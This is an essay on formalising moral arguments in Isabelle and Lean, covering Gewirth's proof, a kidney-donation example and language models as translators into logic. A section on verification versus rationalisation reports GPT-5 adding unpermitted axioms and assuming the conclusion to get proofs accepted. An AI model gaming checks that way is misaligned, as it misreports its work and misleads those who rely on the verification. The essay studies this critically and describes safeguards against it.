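Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, encoded the argument in Isabelle/HOL. They extended Carmo and Jones's logic with the philosopher David Kaplan's treatment of the word "I". In Kaplan's logic, a sentence is true or false in a *context*, which includes a speaker. "I am the speaker" is true in every context, so it is *a priori*, although "I" refers to different people in different contexts. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use this to express what every agent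 must accept from her own point of view.

They took three premises from Gewirth: agents regard their purposes as good, whatever an agent needs for a good purpose is also good for her, and every purpose requires freedom and well-being. These don't imply that anybody has a right. The researchers had to add or repair several others:

| Added premise | What it is for |
|---|---|
| If someone is an agent, it is a priori that she is | lets one agent recognise another |
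| Anything possible is obligatory, given that it is a priori good for the agent | gets from "good" to "ought" |
| Freedom and well-being are possible but not guaranteed | lets them be obligatory, since the logic has no obligations to do the impossible or the inevitable |
| If something ought to be so, it ought to be possible | gets from "I ought to have freedom" to "I ought to be able to have it" |
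| Someone interferes with something exactly when it is not possible | gets from there to "nobody ought to interfere" |

The fourth repairs "ought implies can". That principle already holds in the logic, but it means only that an agent can do what she ought to do, not that others should leave her able to do it. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), Fuenmayor and Benzmüller argue that the new version is closer to what Gewirth wrote. Nitpick found a model with two possible worlds that satisfies all the premises, and Isabelle can check the whole proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop.

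In the 2018 theorem, each agent, from her own point of view, has a right to freedom and well-being. This is weaker than Gewirth's conclusion, because an egoist could accept it without recognising anyone else's right. In April 2019, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added a stronger version in which every agent must accept that all agents have this right.

### A premise that proves too much

The checked proof reaches step (4) by a different route from Gewirth's. It derives the goodness of freedom and well-being from the second added premise and the premise that they are possible, without using the fact that the agent acts or that she values her purpose.

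It can do this because, in Carmo and Jones's logic, nothing is obligatory under a condition that can't be true. Under the second added premise, every possible state of affairs is obligatory on the condition that it is a priori good for the agent, so the premise implies that this condition can be true. A sentence that is a priori in one possible world is a priori in all of them, so if the condition can be true, it is true. The premise was supposed to describe what follows if something is a priori good, but it implies that every possible state of affairs is a priori good for everyone.

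One such state is my lacking freedom and well-being, which is possible because they aren't guaranteed. The same steps therefore prove that I have a right to lack them.

Nitpick didn't report a contradiction because this version of Carmo and Jones's logic allows someone to be obligated both to be free and not to be free. In a logic that passed Singh's test, which requires that obligations never contradict each other, these premises would have been inconsistent and Nitpick would have found no model.

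The problem can be repaired by writing the premise as an ordinary conditional: if something is a priori good for an agent, and is possible but not guaranteed, then it ought to be so. This no longer implies that the condition is true, so the proof has to go through Gewirth's steps:

1. I act for a purpose, so I am an agent. By the first added premise, I am an agent in every context.
2. In every context, then, I have a purpose that is good for me, and I need freedom and well-being to achieve it.
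3. My freedom and well-being are therefore good for me in every context, which makes them a priori good.
4. By the repaired premise, I ought to have them.

The rest of the proof needs no changes. The right to lack freedom and well-being no longer follows, and the argument now depends on the fact that the agent acts, as Gewirth intended.

### What critics can still deny

Even with this repair, a critic can reject the step from "good for me" to "ought". Andrew Chitty argues that an agent claims freedom and well-being only on prudential grounds, because she needs them, and that this doesn't commit her to granting them to others. Beyleveld and Bos defend Gewirth against this objection in *The Foundational Role of the Principle of Instrumental Reason in Gewirth's Argument*. Isabelle can't settle the dispute, because the encoding uses the same "ought" for what I ought to do for my own sake and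 what other people owe me. The critic therefore can't express within the encoding the objection that the word changes its meaning in the added premise.

The difference also matters for the repaired version of "ought implies can". A chess player may think that she ought to attack her opponent's king without thinking that her opponent ought to leave her able to do it. If the agent's "ought" is prudential, as Chitty thinks, she can likewise accept that she ought to protect her freedom and still deny that anyone else has a duty to respect it.

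The definition of interference is also doubtful, because it implies that whenever something is impossible, somebody is interfering with it. If an incurable disease makes a man's well-being impossible, it follows that somebody is interfering with his well-being. The definition also makes a right to non-interference equivalent to a demand that freedom and well-being be possible, which is much more than most people mean by being left alone. A weaker premise, that interference makes something impossible but other things can too, avoids the absurd result about disease. It still supports the step to "nobody ought to interfere" if whatever is necessary for meeting an obligation is also obligatory, but Carmo and Jones's logic doesn't generally allow that inference.

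## What a checked proof certifies, and the step from words to logic

Isabelle accepted the published proof of Gewirth's principle, although one of its premises also gives everyone a right to lack freedom. Such faults are easier to find if we distinguish four problems a formal moral argument can have: a step may fail to follow from earlier ones, the premises may contradict each other, a formula may misrepresent the sentence it translates, or a premise may be false or disputable.

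### One argument and four faults

Suppose Ruth wants to give a kidney to her brother, who will die without one. A colleague of her surgeon objects:

1. It is wrong for a doctor to harm a patient.
2. Removing Ruth's healthy kidney harms her.
3. So it is wrong to remove Ruth's kidney.

In the proof assistant Lean, the argument looks like this:

```
axiom Act     : Type
axiom removal : Act              -- removing Ruth's kidney
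axiom Harms   : Act → Prop
axiom Wrong   : Act → Prop

axiom p1 : ∀ x, Harms x → Wrong x
axiom p2 : Harms removal

theorem conclusion : Wrong removal := p1 removal p2
```

The first four lines introduce the vocabulary. The last line states the conclusion and its proof, which applies p1 to the removal. Lean accepts it. The same argument can illustrate all four faults:

| Fault | How it could arise | What the software can do |
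|---|---|---|
| Invalid step | The colleague argues from "every wrong act is harmful" instead of p1 | Lean rejects the proof, and a model finder can describe a case in which the removal is harmful but not wrong |
| Inconsistent premises | He also believes that saving a life is never wrong and that the removal will save one | A theorem prover can derive a contradiction if it searches for long enough |
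| Mistranslation | By sentence 1 he meant harm without consent, but p1 has no exceptions | No check fails, because the code doesn't mention consent |
| False or disputed premise | He means p1 exactly as written, but other surgeons reject it | Lean takes p1 as given |

Software can sometimes help detect mistranslation too. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) describes an exercise in which students translate Chisholm's four sentences about Jones into standard deontic logic. There are three obvious translations and a fourth that writes the second sentence as g → O t and the third as O(¬g → ¬t). The software shows that one translation is inconsistent and that in each of the other three at least one sentence follows from another. The English sentences seem consistent and independent, so all four translations must be wrong. But a translation that passed both tests could still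 be wrong in some other way.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement the user intended. It also explains that a theorem proved from someone's own axioms holds only relative to those axioms. The colleague could make this explicit by moving his premises into the theorem, so that it reads "If p1 and p2 are true, it is wrong to remove Ruth's kidney." Lean can prove this without any moral axiom, and Ruth can accept it without changing her mind about the operation.

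### Proofs from contradictory premises

If an argument's premises contradict each other, they cannot all be true while the conclusion is false, so the argument is valid whatever its conclusion. Logicians call a proof from such premises *vacuous*.

If the colleague adds his other two beliefs as p3 ("saving a life is never wrong") and p4 ("the removal will save a life"), his premises contradict each other. Lean will then accept proofs that the removal is wrong, that it isn't, and that the surgeon ought to rob a bank, and every step in each proof will be correct.

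A critic can learn more from Lean's command `#print axioms`, which lists the axioms a proof uses. For the original theorem, the list includes p1 and p2 but not p3 or p4. A model finder can easily show that p1 and p2 are consistent, for example with a model containing a single act that is both harmful and wrong. So this proof isn't vacuous, even though the colleague's beliefs as a whole are contradictory. A proof that the surgeon ought to rob a bank has to use all four premises, so the list shows the critic which ones to test for a contradiction.

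The list of axioms a proof depends on also shows which premises it doesn't use. Singh's proof about lying, for example, never used the definition of a lie. In ordinary mathematics the list is usually short, because most proofs in Lean need only three built-in axioms. A moral argument nearly always needs additional axioms, and critics will want to dispute those.

### Language models as translators

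Someone has to turn the English sentences into formulas, and researchers now often give this job to language models. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, tested how well it works with different logics. They wrote or adapted 103 cases, each with premises, a conclusion and an explanation of how the premises lead to it. Bioethics supplies 47 of them, including 13 about euthanasia. The rest cover classical logic, common sense, default assumptions, and words such as "must" and "may". Their system handles each case as follows:

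1. A language model translates the case into one of four logics, which the researchers defined in Isabelle with the LogiKEy method.
2. The system checks the syntax and looks for contradictions among the premises, to prevent vacuous proofs.
3. Isabelle's automatic tools search for a proof of the conclusion.
4. If they fail, the model receives the step that failed and rewrites the explanation. It can do this up to three times.

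The table shows how often the system ended with a proof.

| Logic | All cases, GPT-4o | All cases, DeepSeek-V1 | Bioethics, GPT-4o | Bioethics, DeepSeek-V1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 39.81% | 42.72% | 12.77% | 14.89% |
| Standard deontic logic | 77.67% | 76.70% | 76.60% | 68.09% |
| Åqvist's system E | 51.46% | 60.19% | 38.30% | 53.19% |
| Carmo and Jones's logic | 74.76% | 61.17% | 82.98% | 65.96% |

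GPT-4o with standard deontic logic, the simplest of the three deontic logics, had the best overall result, 77.67%. First-order logic, which has "all" and "some" but no operator for obligation, did much worse. The gap was largest in bioethics, where GPT-4o obtained proofs for 6 of the 47 cases with first-order logic, compared with 39 with Carmo and Jones's logic. In first-order logic, the model has to invent a predicate such as "is a reason for" and then supply every link between reasons and obligations itself. But first-order logic did best on common sense, with 8 proofs out of 10, compared with 5 for standard deontic logic.

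These figures count proofs and don't measure how good the arguments are. Farjami and colleagues take no position on how anyone should decide the cases, and they didn't assess whether a person would naturally give the rewritten explanations.

### The feverish patient

In one of their cases, a patient who is severely confused because of a high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save her life. The other premises are that one should respect autonomy and that promoting wellbeing is good, and the conclusion is that the doctor ought to treat her. According to the explanation, a refusal would normally be a reason not to treat, but this patient isn't mentally competent, so her refusal doesn't express an autonomous decision. This undercuts the reason not to treat, so only the reason to treat remains.

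Only Carmo and Jones's logic led to a proof. There, the model wrote both reasons as conditional obligations and added a new sentence giving the duty to provide life-saving treatment precedence when a refusal is not autonomous. In standard deontic logic, the model represented each reason by a single symbol, so nothing connected the reasons to what the doctor ought to do. Further explanatory sentences didn't produce a proof.

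Many doctors would agree with the verdict, but the new sentence changes the explanation. Originally, the refusal was not a reason against treating. If the duty to treat merely takes precedence, the refusal is still a reason, and the doctor has overridden it.

The model encoded the new sentence as "given that the refusal is not autonomous, the doctor ought to treat". The conclusion follows from this obligation and the fact that the refusal isn't autonomous, so the proof might not use the principles about autonomy and wellbeing.

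The encoded reason against treatment may also cause a problem. If it means that, given a refusal, the doctor ought not to treat, then applying the same rule to the patient's refusal gives the opposite verdict. Carmo and Jones's logic allows conflicting obligations, so a test for contradictions wouldn't detect this conflict. A user would have to use Isabelle to check whether the premises also imply that the doctor ought not to treat.

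### Newer models

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1 are well behind the models of late 2026, which would probably produce more proofs. Researchers have tested newer models mainly on other material. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to translate short everyday inferences into Isabelle. With the best methods, Isabelle accepted 99.7% of the results, but only 66.3% were both accepted and judged faithful to the original by a language model. If a model can nearly always write something that Isabelle accepts, acceptance is weak evidence that the translation is faithful.

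Longer sets of rules are harder for models. *DeonticBench* (2026) contains 6,232 tasks about taxes, airline baggage, immigration and housing law, which models can solve directly or by translating the rules into the logic programming language Prolog. When it appeared in April, the best scores on its hard subsets were 44.4% for tax calculations and 46.6 out of 100 for housing law.

### Verification or rationalisation?

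In the repair procedure, the conclusion stays fixed while the model changes the reasons for it. This can be legitimate, because people leave out premises they find obvious, and a failed proof can show what is missing. But a model can make any conclusion provable by adding the premise "if all this is true, the conclusion is true". A proof after repairs therefore verifies the repaired explanation, not the original one. Someone still has to decide whether the original author would accept the changes.

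In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for cheating of this kind on 303 logic problems. When GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the premises, conclusion and proof in Lean in a single pass, they generally admitted failure if they couldn't find an honest proof. The researchers then had the models write the premises first and told them not to change these while looking for a proof. GPT-5 still added axioms in 107 cases. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, it assumed the conclusion. GPT-5 tended to do this after earlier attempts had failed.

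DeepSeek-R1 rarely added axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises at the start. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion to test is that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. The problem leaves out the rule connecting them, which is that a country that won the most medals in an event's location won the most medals at that event. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already mentioned the Olympics, so the premise and the conclusion became the same formula. Comparing the premises before and after the proof catches GPT-5's additions but not this mistake.

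Repairs can also spoil a good translation. Xu and colleagues show that if a system keeps every revision that brings the translation closer to acceptance by the prover, it will keep some that change the meaning, even when another check has flagged them.

Fixing the premises in advance prevents some of these abuses. With Lean's *comparator* tool, one person writes the statement to prove and lists the permitted axioms. The tool then rejects any proof that changes the statement or uses other axioms. For a moral argument, the permitted axioms could be premises that both sides have agreed on.

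Another safeguard is to try to prove the opposite conclusion as well. Kim and colleagues did this for their problems, since at most one of the two proofs should succeed if the translation is faithful. The test also exposed seven published problems with contradictory premises. In ethics, both proofs may succeed even when the translations are faithful, because the repairs can add moral premises. A model asked to prove the opposite verdict about the feverish patient could add the premise that even a confused refusal takes precedence over the benefit of treatment. Neither proof would settle what the doctor ought to do, but comparing them would show which premise the verdict depends on.

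Rewarding models for good moral arguments can make them more decisive without making them more accurate, even when no proofs are involved. *Consistency Is Not Validity* reports an experiment in which a small model argued about dilemmas from classic novels and judged its own arguments. A solver had confirmed for 156 of 185 candidate dilemmas that the agent could meet either duty but not both. It could not check whether the encoding of a dilemma matched the novel, and it had no information about which duty was weightier. After training, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict on ambiguous cases 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted the user's framing of a problem more often. The researchers warn that the method could produce persuasive rationalisations of a verdict chosen in advance.

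### Checking the statement in mathematics

Mathematicians now face the same problem of translation, because machines have made formal proofs much easier to produce. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts that Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days in 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Within a day, several independent checkers had accepted it and the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library had certified it, but nobody had yet written out the argument for human readers.

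Fukui argues that the important review had taken place years earlier, when mathematicians wrote and checked the formal statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced a statement of the hypothesis for Lean's library. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. The function has no value at 1, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere. If Lean's value at 1 had been 0, an early version of the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to the real hypothesis. The value is about −0.98, and the current version excludes the point anyway.

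Less famous statements get less scrutiny. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used language models to audit 161 formal descriptions of what small programs should do. They found that 80 were arguably wrong, and that the English text of 13 others could reasonably be read another way. The descriptions' creators accepted every finding. The usual test of a new translation is to prove it equivalent to the reference version, but this test also succeeds if no program could satisfy either of them.

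In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) had AI agents prove a theorem in algebraic geometry. Ilin and Nugent wrote the statement themselves and used only definitions already in Lean's library, so that the agents couldn't define a term in a way that made the theorem trivial. The agents produced a complete proof in nine days of work, along with 62 definitions of their own. An expert thought only one of these definitions was well designed. The other 61 were poor mainly because other mathematicians would find them hard to reuse, not because they made the theorem false.

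### Words whose meaning is disputed

Moral philosophers have no agreed library from which to take a definition of "harm". On one account, an act harms someone if it damages her body, so removing Ruth's kidney harms her. On another, an act harms someone only if it leaves her worse off overall than she would otherwise have been. Ruth may be better off with one kidney and a living brother, so on this account p2 could be false.

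If the modeller leaves "Harms" undefined, as in the Lean code, the argument may seem better than it is. A reader may accept p1 because she thinks doctors should not leave patients worse off overall, and p2 because the operation damages Ruth's body. These are different senses of "harm", but Lean treats "Harms" as the same predicate in both premises, so it accepts the proof. A definition would prevent this, but someone can object to any definition that it isn't what "harm" means.

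Mathematicians can test a formal definition against facts they already agree on. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, one mathematician linked the formal theorem to equivalent statements about ordinary arithmetic. Philosophers test definitions of harm against examples too, but they often disagree about the examples.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was also easier to trust because other people had fixed the statement in advance. Fukui recommends more scrutiny when someone proves a statement they chose themselves. In ethics, the person making the argument usually chooses both the premises and the wording.

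### Is it worth formalising ethics?

Supporters answer that formalisation exposes hidden premises. Fukui, a psychiatrist, had written a sixty-page argument that no three-by-three magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. A reviewer doubted it and suggested formalising it in Lean. When Fukui did so with the help of AI agents, he had to state separately a claim that his paper had passed over, and he realised that he had no proof of it. Gewirth's argument similarly needed several premises that he had not stated.

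Formalisation can also make disagreements more precise. Ruth and her surgeon's colleague can agree that his conclusion follows from p1 and p2, and then argue only about those premises. Failed proofs can be informative too. In the feverish patient's case, the attempts in first-order logic and system E led the model to spell out when a refusal counts as a reason, and the attempts in the other two logics led it to spell out how the reasons determine what the doctor ought to do. A doctor might well want to examine both steps.

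Critics worry that a proof makes a moral verdict seem more authoritative than it is. If a hospital described a treatment policy as "formally verified", patients might think that software had confirmed the policy was right. Publishing the premises alongside the theorem partly addresses this worry. It works for the argument about Ruth, which has two premises, but it helps less when the mistake is inside a technical definition, as with Singh's "well-formed" maxims, because few patients or doctors could find it.

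Another objection is that formal arguments leave out much of moral judgement. *Consistency Is Not Validity* cites critics who consider it a category error to treat ethics as sorting cases under fixed labels. It contrasts this with the approach of philosophers such as Alasdair MacIntyre and Martha Nussbaum, who take stories seriously as a source of moral understanding. Nussbaum emphasises moral perception, the ability to notice what matters in a particular situation. In the bioethics study, the premises already state that the patient is confused. At the bedside, the doctor may struggle to tell confusion from a considered refusal that she dislikes, and competence comes in degrees.

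If Ross is right that no general principle determines which reason is weightier, the modeller has to add the judgement about the particular case as a premise. The proof will then be correct, but it will give nobody a new reason to accept that judgement.

Software that accepts a proof doesn't warn that a relevant fact is missing. Lean, for example, accepts the argument against removing Ruth's kidney although nothing in the code records that she wants to give it. Defenders can reply that a proof isn't meant to replace perception, and that a modeller can add any missing fact, but somebody must first notice the omission without the software's help.
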